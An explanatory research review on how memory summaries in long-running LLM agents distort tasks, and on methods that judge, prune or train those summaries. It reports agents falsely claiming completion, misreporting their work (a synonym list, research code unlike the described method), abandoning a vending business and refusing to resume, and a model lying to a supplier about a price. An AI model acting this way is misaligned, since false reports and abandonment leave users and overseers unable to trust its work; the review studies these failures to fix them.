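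The highest percentages also overstate how much the model made up. OpenClaw puts the user's task first among the pending requests in every summary, and Jev does not count the task as a source. The 667 summaries contain 1,384 pending requests, so about half of these requests just restate the task.

Jev is also strict. In a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, 96.9% of the entries it accepted had a source, but it accepted only 64.2% of those that had one. The sample was half decisions and half to-dos, so at the rates in the table Jev would have accepted about 55.6% of it. The share that really had a source would then be

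$$\frac{0.556 \times 0.969}{0.642} \approx 0.84$$

That leaves about 16% without a source, compared with the 44% that Jev would have rejected. The estimate is rough because half of the sample came from failed runs, which were a minority of all runs. Min and Chen describe their percentages as upper bounds.

### A movie list and other failures

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen excluded nine of these because they came from a group of tasks with a faulty reference solution. For the other 35, language models following a written protocol identified the action behind the failed check. In 29 runs, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The apps' earlier outputs supported four of these entries, contradicted three, and did neither for the other 22.

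In one task, the user wants to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The user's note contains more titles than Leslie asked for, so the agent has to select from it. At compaction, the model writes the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". The recipient and the list are real, but the to-do omits the need to select titles, and the agent sends every title in the note. The agent still had the phrase "as per their request" in its context and could have looked up Leslie's message again, but it followed the to-do.

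The to-do records something to be done, so it is not an invented event. It belongs to the largest group of failures, 15 runs in which the summary changed the meaning of the task. In another five runs, the summary invented something to deliver. One task was only to refund a payment, but the summary added a to-do to verify and report the transaction. The agent ended the task with the answer 8217, although the task called for no answer.

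Only three failures came from entries that contradicted an app's output. One summary recorded a total of $531.00 for a roommate when the transactions showed a different amount, and the agent used the wrong figure in its final sum. The remaining six entries repeated an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. A partial result marked complete could make the agent stop early, but the analysis does not count early stops.

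These 35 runs are not all independent evidence. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three with similar instructions, as *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) describes, and one group produced nine of the failures. When Min and Chen counted each kind of failure once per group, the agent had followed a summary entry in 15 of 19 cases. An agent that followed an entry might have made the same mistake without it, since agents with the full history also misread tasks.

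A warning may not be enough to stop agents from following such entries. Another framework, Hermes Agent, begins every summary with a notice to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". In tests by Min and colleagues with the model MiniMax-M3, agents solved 65.2% of AppWorld tasks with Hermes's summaries and 71.4% with OpenClaw's. The two prompts differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show what effect the notice had.

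### Removing entries without a source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, deletes unsupported entries before the agent sees them. It has three stages:

1. **Generate.** The usual model writes a summary with the usual prompt.
2. **Judge.** The software splits the summary into entries and searches the outputs since the last compaction for passages related to each one. Jev reads the entries and passages together with the task, the latest exchange and the previous summary. For each entry, it gives the probability that some of the information came from an output or from the previous summary.
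3. **Prune.** The software deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The agent continues from the shorter summary, which also becomes the "previous summary" at the next compaction.

In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have set meditation to "no", but the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out. With that entry, the agent deleted the meditation line and failed in two of three runs, but succeeded in the third. Jev gave the entry a probability of 0.15. Without the entry, the agent followed the user's own words and succeeded in all three runs.

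The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench tests office work with documents, spreadsheets and email. In the last row, the summarizing model replaces Jev as judge.

| Context | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 78.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| OpenClaw summary | 64.3 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
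| Summary pruned with Jev | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Summary pruned by the same model | 75.6 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70.5 |

Pruning with Jev helped in all four settings, though the smallest gain was two of 95 tasks. The average success rate rose in three settings and fell by one percentage point in the fourth. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task, and the agent used fewer tokens overall because its summaries were shorter. Self-judging was unreliable, partly because the model was less consistent than Jev. When Min and Chen repeated each request five times, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer on 8.6% of entries and Jev on 2.1%.

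It is less clear why pruning works, since unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones. The most plausible explanation is that the agent can still see the user's instructions, so deleting a paraphrase loses little information and makes the agent rely on the original wording. Comparing pruned summaries with summaries that have no to-do section would show how much the judge contributes.

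Pruning would be riskier in a long conversation, where earlier requests might remain only in the summary. Even with the instructions in view, it did harm in one AppWorld task, where the judge removed a correct note that restricted a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the task, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs. Pruning also cannot restore anything the summary left out.

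### One chance to catch a false entry

Source-Judged Compaction accepts the previous summary as a source. Otherwise, Jev would delete true facts from earlier in the task, because it has access only to recent outputs at each compaction. The weakness is that a false entry needs to pass only once, because the summary containing it counts as its source at the next compaction.

Suppose Jev wrongly accepts a certain false entry one time in five. If it checked the entry against the original outputs at three compactions, and its errors were independent, the entry's chance of surviving all three would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Under the actual rule, the chance stays close to 20% as long as the summarizing model keeps copying the entry.

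Jev removed 29.9% to 39.6% of entries at the first compaction, depending on the setting, but only 8.8% to 17.7% at later ones. Min and Chen attribute the drop to entries that had already passed an earlier check.

The rule also limits where information can come from but doesn't require it to still be true. The ScienceWorld agent's claim about the pot could have satisfied the rule at every update, because the previous summary always contained it. An agent's record that it has sent a payment could likewise stay in its summary after the app reports that the payment failed.

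Plans are copied less often than that kind of claim. Without pruning, 20.5% of unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary. Min and Chen give no such figure for recorded facts, which may last longer. A system could store the original output with each entry so that a later check could consult it.

### Agents that did not stop

Min and colleagues studied the last decision of a run, where the agent had called "complete_task". They took AppWorld runs by MiniMax-M3 that had been compacted at least once and returned to the moment before that call. They kept the task and the state of the apps the same and gave the model one of three versions of the past: the actual summary, the most recent part of the history cut to the same length, or the full history. They sampled ten next actions for each version. The table shows the results with a limit of about 2,000 tokens.

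| What the model read | Stopped | Stopped in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Most recent history | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

The required form is a bare answer if the task asks a question and no answer otherwise. With the summary, the model more often kept working or gave an answer nobody had requested, as in the refund task. When it did stop, it used the right form 84% of the time, compared with 88% and 91% in the other two conditions, so the main problem was that it did not stop. The gap remained with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

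If the chance of stopping stayed the same at every step, the model would take an average of $1/0.446 - 1 \approx 1.2$ further actions with a summary, 0.3 with the most recent history and 0.5 with the full history. These further actions are usually harmless if they are searches, but not if they repeat a payment or message.

Min and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures the order of events, so the agent loses track of how far it has got in the task. The most recent history contains the final actions and their results, which may make it obvious that nothing is left to do. The summary prompt also includes an instruction to list next steps, which could encourage the model to find something else to do. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

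The test also cannot detect premature stops, only failures to stop, because every decision point comes from the end of a run, where stopping is usually right. Some of the original runs may have ended too early. If so, a model that continued was doing better than the table suggests. To measure premature stopping, researchers would have to choose moments when a subgoal was still open and compare how often the model stopped there.

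### Blocked actions, repeated actions and a revised prompt

In the same study, the researchers also restored the state of the apps at 590 compactions and let the agent take up to five actions, using either the new summary or the context it had replaced. The first action produced an error about 11 percentage points more often with the summary. Agents with summaries also repeated more of their earlier calls, especially from the second action onwards. This fits an agent that runs into an error and then tries to recover information it already had.

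These measurements became the basis for TRACE, a method for improving the summary prompt without retraining any model. For a summary $s$, let $G$ be the number of actions in a short continuation that fail or repeat an earlier call. The score is

$$Q(s) = -\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{summary } s] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{context before compaction}]\bigr)$$

Comparing the two continuations matters because agents also make mistakes with the full context. Min and colleagues generated three summaries at each of 12 compactions and kept the best and worst from each set. In another call, MiniMax-M3 read these pairs, without seeing the actions behind the scores, and wrote five new prompts. The researchers then ran the agent twice on the development tasks and chose the prompt with the most tasks solved both times.

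On the test tasks, the new prompt raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% with the full history. The same prompt helped another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, much more, raising its success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it achieved with the full history.

Some of this improvement may come from advice specific to AppWorld rather than from better summaries in general. For example, the new prompt explains where to find the user's relatives and login details. It also specifies when to leave out the answer and requires the list of next steps to end with a call to "complete_task". That requirement addresses late stopping directly, but the study does not repeat the stopping test with the new prompt.

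The score can miss invented events. If a summary falsely records a step as done, the agent may skip it and stop at once. It then makes no errors and repeats nothing, so the false summary scores well. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss such silent errors. Choosing the final prompt by success on whole tasks offers some protection.

A summary prompt can introduce false information. When a wrong variable name in a summary caused an error, early versions of TRACE often added a rule that variables do not persist between sessions. They do persist in AppWorld, as stated in the agent's instructions. The researchers fixed this by including those instructions when they asked for a new prompt. A prompt from ACON, a rival method, includes the suggested reminder "Memory resets; re-create VARS before use", which is also wrong in AppWorld.

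### Following a compaction to the end of the task

A few actions cannot show whether the task eventually succeeds. In a follow-up, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, let the agent finish. They examined 197 compactions in AppWorld and ran nine continuations from each summary and nine from the context it had replaced, with no further compaction. The harm from one compaction is

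$$H = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{context before}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{summary})$$

They also prove that the overall loss from compaction equals the expected sum of these harms over a run. Three compactions with harms of 0, 0.6 and 0 therefore cause the same loss as three with harms of 0.2 each, but fixing a single summary would eliminate the whole loss only in the first case.

AppWorld was closer to that first case. Only 11 of the 197 compactions lowered the chance of success by more than half. The rest of the run was longer on average after 151 compactions, but only 12 of those added more than five steps. Even in failed runs, 43 of 67 compactions left the chance of success unchanged. With nine continuations per condition, some of the smaller differences will be due to chance.

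The researchers used the harmful cases to revise the OpenClaw prompt, a method they call PAIR. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of AppWorld tasks solved in all three runs rose from 68.5% to 79.8%, about the same as the 78.6% with the full history. These continuations could include early stops, but the results do not separate those from wrong actions or runs that reached the step limit.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on early stopping. It uses 200 successful runs on web searches, coding tasks and workspace tasks with files and tools. It replaces the history with a summary a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through a run. The agent must then finish using no more actions than the original run needed. Because work remains at all of these points, the test can reveal premature stops as well as late ones.

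With the full history, the agent had solved every task in all three attempts. With summaries about a tenth of the original length, it solved an average of 56.7% of the tasks across 12 summarizing models, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. On the 25 workspace tasks, which most resemble AppWorld, the scores ranged from 8% to 56%.

Chen and colleagues found that agents failed in different ways depending on the fault in the summary. When the summary lost information or progress, agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions. They were more likely to stop early when the summary presented tentative evidence as settled or dropped established progress.

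This supports a link between a distorted summary and an early stop, but it comes from an analysis of failed runs, not an experiment that changed one entry at a time. Also, a tentative finding recorded as a conclusion is a wrong inference, not an invented event.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Source-Judged Compaction compares a summary with the history it summarizes, while *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with what the agent does next. Normally an agent waits for the summary and then acts from it, so its later behaviour cannot serve as an independent check. In *Slipstream*, the agent keeps working from the full history while another call to the model writes the summary, which gives the agent time for about two steps in web searches and four in coding tasks.

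A judge model then reads the summary and these steps. It gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well the summary's open items match what the agent went on to do, and one for how well the summary preserves the facts the agent used. If the average is at least 7, the agent switches to the summary, with the new steps added. Otherwise, the system first repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

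In one web search, the agent had established that an 18-inch-tall performer was Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead. An agent working from that summary searched for the wrong person and never recovered. With Slipstream, the judge could reject the summary because it could see that the original agent was still looking for Tom Thumb.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, at three compaction lengths per task type. The success rate rose in all 12 combinations, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points in coding and 1.3 to 4.6 in web search. Runs were 11% to 40% faster because the agent no longer waited. When the researchers removed the judge but kept the parallel work, coding accuracy stayed close to the original level, so the accuracy gain came from checking the summaries.

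They attribute about 90% of compaction failures to omissions and the rest to summaries that added or changed information. This seems to conflict with Min and Chen's finding that most failing actions carried out an unsupported entry. Part of the difference may come from how failures are classified. The movie to-do omits Leslie's selection and also gives the agent a new instruction, so it could count as an omission or an addition. The studies also used different tasks and models.

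Slipstream's judge includes a check that can help prevent early stopping. If the summary lists nothing left to do but the agent is still searching, the prompt sets the first score to 0. This limits the average to 5 at most, and the system rejects the summary before the agent can act on it. The check is weaker when a summary wrongly marks one subgoal as finished but leaves others open. If the agent spends its next few steps on an open subgoal, those steps don't contradict the false entry.

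## Coding and research agents that record unfinished work as done

A coding agent can test its program and still mistake unfinished work for finished work. Its tests may cover only part of what the user asked for, or it may stop without running any. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports premature claims of completion in the summaries that coding agents write at compaction. Other studies recorded agents that stopped too early but did not trace those stops to a memory summary.

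### Three faults in coding summaries

Li and colleagues studied summaries from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The poorer summaries had three recurring faults:

- **Misdiagnosed failures.** The summary records that tests failed but gives the wrong cause, or it omits the failure.
- **Misrepresented repository states.** A temporary choice made while debugging appears as the final solution.
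- **Premature claims of completion.** The summary treats passing tests as proof that the work is done, although the code still violates an explicit requirement.

An agent can claim completion prematurely without inventing an event. Here the tests did pass, but the agent wrongly inferred that no work remained. Such a claim could lead directly to an early stop. Li and colleagues do not report how often each fault occurred or whether any agent stopped because of one.

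In the paper's main example, a test run failed because of a database problem and a later run succeeded. At compaction, the summary recorded the old failure as the current state of the tests, so the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. The reverse error, recording an old success as current after a later edit has undone it, could make an agent stop too early.

They contrast this with a summary by an agent they had trained to write summaries. This summary recorded which attempts to write a file had failed, how those attempts had corrupted the source code, and why the task was still incomplete. The agent then repaired the file, finished the change and checked it. The two agents had different histories, so the better summary may not be the only reason for the better result.

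### Training an agent to summarize and continue

During training, the model works on a task until it has fewer than 10,240 tokens of context left, then writes a summary under nine headings, including errors, pending tasks and current work. It continues from this summary and the two most recent exchanges, which the software keeps word for word. The prompt includes an instruction to treat these exchanges as "the source of truth for the latest state". The model can compact its context this way up to three times per task.

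The reward depends only on whether the finished code is correct, and it applies to the summaries as well as the actions. Li and colleagues did not reward summary quality separately, because a hand-designed measure might miss details that matter later. As in Cursor's training, an inaccurate summary in a successful run still receives the reward. But an agent that stops early because of a false claim of completion will usually miss the reward, so the training discourages the most harmful claims.

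The software trains on each stretch of a run separately. Without a correction, the final reward would seem to arrive at the end of every stretch, and an early summary would get too much credit or blame. The correction is

$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

Here $A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the uncorrected training signal for token $i$ in stretch $s$, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later stretches. The product $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1. If it were 0.9999 and the model wrote another 10,000 tokens, the signal would shrink to about 37% of its original size. A false entry near the end of a run therefore affects training more than an early one.

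The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two models, averaged over three evaluations with compaction. The SWE-bench figures cover 200 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench, GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.5 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 62.5 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
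| With compaction, training only the actions | 54.5 | 64.5 | 12.4 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, training actions and summaries | 56.0 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 26.2 |

Training the summaries as well as the actions helped in every column, though the gains on SWE-bench were only three or four tasks. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only its summarizer. Success on SWE-bench ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on which model wrote the summaries.

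### Scoring the summaries

To measure fidelity, Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 each summary and the parts of the run before and after it. The model scored five aspects from 0 to 5 and had to cite evidence from the run. It did not penalize a summary for omitting facts that were clear from the two preserved exchanges. The comparison covered 79 samples, each judged three times.

| Aspect | Trained without compaction | Trained with CompactionRL |
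|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state, including what is complete | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Past failures | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The average gain of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so it could be negligible. The share of poor scores (0 to 2) fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. On tasks where both agents compacted their history, the CompactionRL agent succeeded on 38.1% and the other agent on 28.6%. Those percentages would fit eight and six successes in 21 tasks, so the difference may be only two tasks.

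The scores also do not show whether false claims of completion became rarer, because the judge's single score for the current state combines such claims with errors about files, tests and code.

### Finishing in fewer than 100 turns

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) measured early stopping directly. In each of 104 tasks, the agent gets a requirements document and an empty folder and has to write a complete Python library. The agent ends the run by calling a "finish" tool. The original library's tests, which the agent cannot see, then measure how much of the agent's version works.

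They define early termination as a finish call before 100 turns. A run counts as "non-finish" if the agent never makes the call because it waits for a user to reply or runs out of time.

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average turns | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70.2 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 180.7 | 37.0% |

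These models all date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The definition is based on how soon an agent stops, not how much work is left, so it counts an agent that completes a small library in 90 turns as stopping early but not one that abandons a large library after 150.

Claude Sonnet 4 called "finish" in 102 of the 104 runs, but only five of its libraries passed every hidden test. It therefore called "finish" at least 97 times on a library that still failed a test, although its early-termination rate was zero. Some of those failures may involve details that the agent had no way to check.

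Ding and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Thinking stops without running tests because it has already concluded from its reasoning that its code is correct. They call this a "hallucination of verification" but do not test the explanation.

The counts of tool use give this explanation mixed support. Qwen3-Thinking ran about nine terminal commands per task, compared with 33 for Qwen3-Instruct, a related model without the extended reasoning. But it also used the editing tool less, making 2.3 editing calls per terminal command compared with Qwen3-Instruct's 1.9, so the difference in checking relative to editing may be small. Also, not every terminal command runs a test. Researchers could test the explanation directly by rejecting finish calls until the agent has run tests, then checking whether it finds more unfinished work. Even if the explanation is right, the false belief would arise in the model's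 reasoning and not necessarily in a memory summary.

### Forgotten failures and superficial success

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for command-line work and examined their failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one run, the agent had to write a winning program for Core War, a game in which programs fight each other in a simulated computer's memory. It wrote a program called Omni, and then the software summarized its history. The agent announced a new strategy but wrote an identical program, which it named "Omni 2". The run eventually timed out. Cheng and colleagues blame the summarization, which had erased the details of earlier failed attempts. The summary's fault was an omission, and it led the agent to repeat work rather than stop early.

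Two other agents did stop early, after relying on superficial evidence. One had to remove warnings about overlong lines from a document by replacing words only with synonyms from a supplied list. It used shorter words of its own choice, confirmed that no warnings remained, and declared the task complete. It also falsely reported that its replacements came from the list. This is an invented event, but it appears in the agent's closing report on the ninth step, not in a memory summary. A source check like Min and Chen's could confirm that the warnings were gone, but not that the task was complete.

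The other agent had to recover text from a file of a machine's movement instructions by working out the shapes the movements traced. Instead, it searched the file for the word "emboss", found the label "Embossed text", and submitted that label as the answer. Cheng and colleagues present these runs as examples and do not say how common each kind of failure was.

A second model that reads the log may not catch such mistakes. In another analysis, Cheng and colleagues took 300 runs that had failed their automatic tests and asked four judge models whether the agent had completed the task. The judges rated 67.7% of the runs complete by majority vote. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of these runs were largely correct and failed on a few critical details, but the analysis cannot rule out that the judges accepted the same superficial evidence as the agents.

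### Stopping with an accurate record

An agent can also stop far too early without any false entry. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out whole research projects, from choosing a hypothesis to reviewing their own report. An agent running on Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns, or about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis, an alternative it rejected and a way to prove the hypothesis wrong, but had run no experiment. Its last message correctly reported that the first stage was complete and ended with "Ready for your next instruction."

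This was premature termination but not false success, because the agent claimed only to have finished the first stage. It apparently treated an autonomous run as a conversation, as GPT-5 often did in *NL2Repo-Bench*. Another Qwen3.7-Max agent started a forecasting job in the background, then asked the user what to do next. This ended its turn, and the software shut down the job before it produced a result. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that time and token limits may contribute to early stops, but a 65-second run was probably not close to its limit.

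Agents also delivered work that their own notes described as defective. Fei and colleagues used a judge agent to inspect the logs, code and reports of 800 runs. In 660 of them, the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw during its self-review but had not fixed it. One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. Its review called the main finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with that finding. Another agent submitted its work with review fields that still contained the placeholder "To be filled in Stage F". The judge's labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

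These cases suggest that an accurate memory is not enough to prevent early stopping. The agents had a correct record of what was wrong or missing, but nothing made them act on it before they finished.

Other research agents did record work that never happened. In 72.1% of runs, the judge found that the code differed fundamentally from the method the agent claimed to use. One report described a cross-check based on a catalogue of 44 items from historical texts, but the agent's code contained no such catalogue. An automatic grader still gave the report full marks. The false entry was in the final report, so it does not show that the agent relied on a false memory earlier in the run.

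### Checklists that start as "not passing"

Agents are more likely to mistake partial work for a finished project when the work spans several sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such a project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. An agent that starts a new session and finds a half-built app has to work out what is missing, and it may wrongly conclude that the app is finished.

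Anthropic's remedy begins with an initializer agent, which writes a progress log, a list of features and a script that starts the app before any coding agent begins work. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list contained more than 200 features with detailed test steps, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. One item required the "New chat" button to create a fresh conversation, and its steps began with opening the main screen and clicking the button. Every feature was initially marked "passes: false". A coding agent then worked through the features one at a time and was supposed to change an entry to "true" only after carrying out the test steps.

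If a free-text summary leaves out a feature, the next session may assume that no work remains. With the checklist, a feature still counts as unfinished when an agent forgets to update its entry, so the likely result is some repeated work. The checklist falsely records a feature as done only if an agent changes the entry without testing the feature properly.

An agent can still record unfinished work as done, because it edits the feature list itself. The initializer wrote the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to improperly change or delete entries there than in an ordinary text document. The agent's tests can also be too narrow. According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often marked features as complete after testing pieces of code, without checking that the features worked for a user.

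A stricter version would have a program run each test and update the entry, much as a program can keep the inventory in ALFWorld. The entry's accuracy would still depend on what the test covers. For example, a program that only counted warnings would have passed the document with the forbidden synonyms.

*NL2Repo-Bench* indicates how much explicit tests can help. When Ding and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 see all the hidden tests while it worked, the share it passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of fully working libraries rose from three to 18 out of 104. A checklist an agent writes for itself would probably help less, because it might omit requirements that the real tests cover.

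In a later design, Anthropic divided the work among a planner, a generator that builds the app and an evaluator. According to a summary of *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, one reason to separate building from evaluation is that agents tend to be overconfident when they grade their own work. The evaluator needs to try the app as well as read the generator's account of it, or it could make the mistake that Cheng and colleagues' judges may have made.

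An agent can also stop early even when its checklist is correct. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too soon when it sensed it was nearing its context limit. The developers responded by resetting the context, but they warn that such fixes can become outdated as models improve. As a more general safeguard, the software could reject any attempt to stop while a feature is still marked "false" and send the agent back to work. The same rule, applied to a list of research stages, would have caught the agent that stopped after four turns.

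## A vending business closed early and a Pokémon game held up

Refusing an agent's attempt to stop may not make it go back to work. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, the software tells the agent to continue whenever it sends a message without using a tool. One agent wrongly concluded that its business was dead and rejected these requests for the rest of the run. This is abandonment, in which an agent gives up a task it could still do. Another agent, playing the video game Pokémon Blue, showed fixation, the continued pursuit of a goal it cannot reach, when it spent many hours looking for an item that does not exist in that game. Neither false belief seems to have started in a memory summary, although summaries and written goals helped preserve false beliefs in the Pokémon game.

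### The business and the agent's memory

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The agent finds wholesalers through a web search and orders from them by email. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies using information about the real companies. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent receives an email about the delivery. A second agent does the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting the cash. Daily sales depend on price, day of the week, season, weather and the range of products. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price.

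At each step, the model reads only the last 30,000 tokens of the history. The software does not write a memory summary, so to keep anything longer, the agent has to save it in a scratchpad, a store of named entries or a database that it can search by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. Each model had five runs.

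### From a delivery date to a closed business

Sonnet had the highest average net worth of the nine models, at $2,218. In its shortest run, however, it gave up after about 18 simulated days. It reached that point through a series of wrong conclusions:

| What happened | What the agent concluded | The true state |
|---|---|---|
| The expected delivery date arrived | The goods were in storage | The goods were still in transit |
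| The second agent could not stock the machine | The vending system had failed | The storage did not yet contain the goods |
| The machine sold nothing | The business would fail after ten days without sales | Only ten consecutive days of unpaid fees would end the run |
| The $2 fee continued after the agent announced the closure | Someone was stealing from a closed business | The business was still open |

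The agent's first mistake was misreading the supplier's confirmation, which gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, but in this simulation they can arrive later in the day. The agent could have waited for the email announcing their arrival or checked its storage again.

The agent kept the false belief and looked for another explanation of the error. It searched for emergency contacts and wrote to executives who did not exist. It then treated a delay as a deadline because it had misremembered the rule. In its 245th message, it announced that the business would close because less than a day remained. In a later message, it reported having $476 left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

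After the closure, the agent reported the daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. When the software told it to continue, it replied in message 391, "The business is dead," and said that no mission could continue. The run went on until message 1,076, but the agent did not return to work.

The arrival had not happened, so it was an invented event, but the published excerpts do not show whether the agent recorded it in its scratchpad. The excerpts begin after the restocking error, so the first mistake is known only from Backlund and Petersson's description. Once the agent had announced the closure, its own emails became part of the history it read at each step. They may have reinforced the belief much as a false summary would, but no experiment removed them to test this.

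This was abandonment rather than false success, because the agent reported failure. The agent had no stop action, but if it had, its announcement would probably have ended the run early.

### How often runs derailed

Every model had runs that went off course, but Backlund and Petersson do not count how many began with a false belief about a delivery. Net worth rose in three of Sonnet's five runs, four of o3-mini's, two of GPT-4o mini's and one of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. A run without growth may not involve a false belief, since a model can also lose money through poor ordering or pricing.

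In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake about deliveries, treating goods in transit as if they had arrived. It later began writing tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, and remained stuck for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro also misjudged a delivery, then wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half of its starting money.

Losing old messages could have caused the models to stop selling. Backlund and Petersson investigated whether long inputs were the cause by comparing the day each model's 30,000-token window filled with the day it stopped selling. The table gives averages over five runs.

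| Model | Window full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | Day 57 | Day 71 |
| GPT-4o | Day 50 | Day 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Day 47 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Day 9 | Day 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length alone cannot explain the failures. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even this higher correlation would not show that a full window causes failure, because a model that sends fewer messages per day takes more days to reach either point.

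The timing does not rule out forgetting either. The agent starts losing old messages only when the window is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that. A test with GPT-4o mini is better evidence against forgetting, because the model did worse with larger windows. But that test had only five runs per window size, and results varied widely. In Sonnet's shortest run, the delivery email was only a few days old, so the agent could probably still read it when it made the first mistake.

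### Vending-Bench in 2026

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since replaced it with *Vending-Bench 2*. The new version covers a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance, so its results are not comparable with the old ones. Deliveries can be late, which makes it riskier for an agent to assume that an order arrived on its expected date. Suppliers may also cheat or go out of business. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders, so higher scores do not come from better models alone.

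In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, without the decline that Backlund and Petersson saw in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

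Andon Labs finds that models still often misremember prices, which makes deliberate lies harder to identify. It therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and soon afterwards told another that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and been refused. Someone who saw only the email to the second supplier could mistake the lie for a faulty memory.

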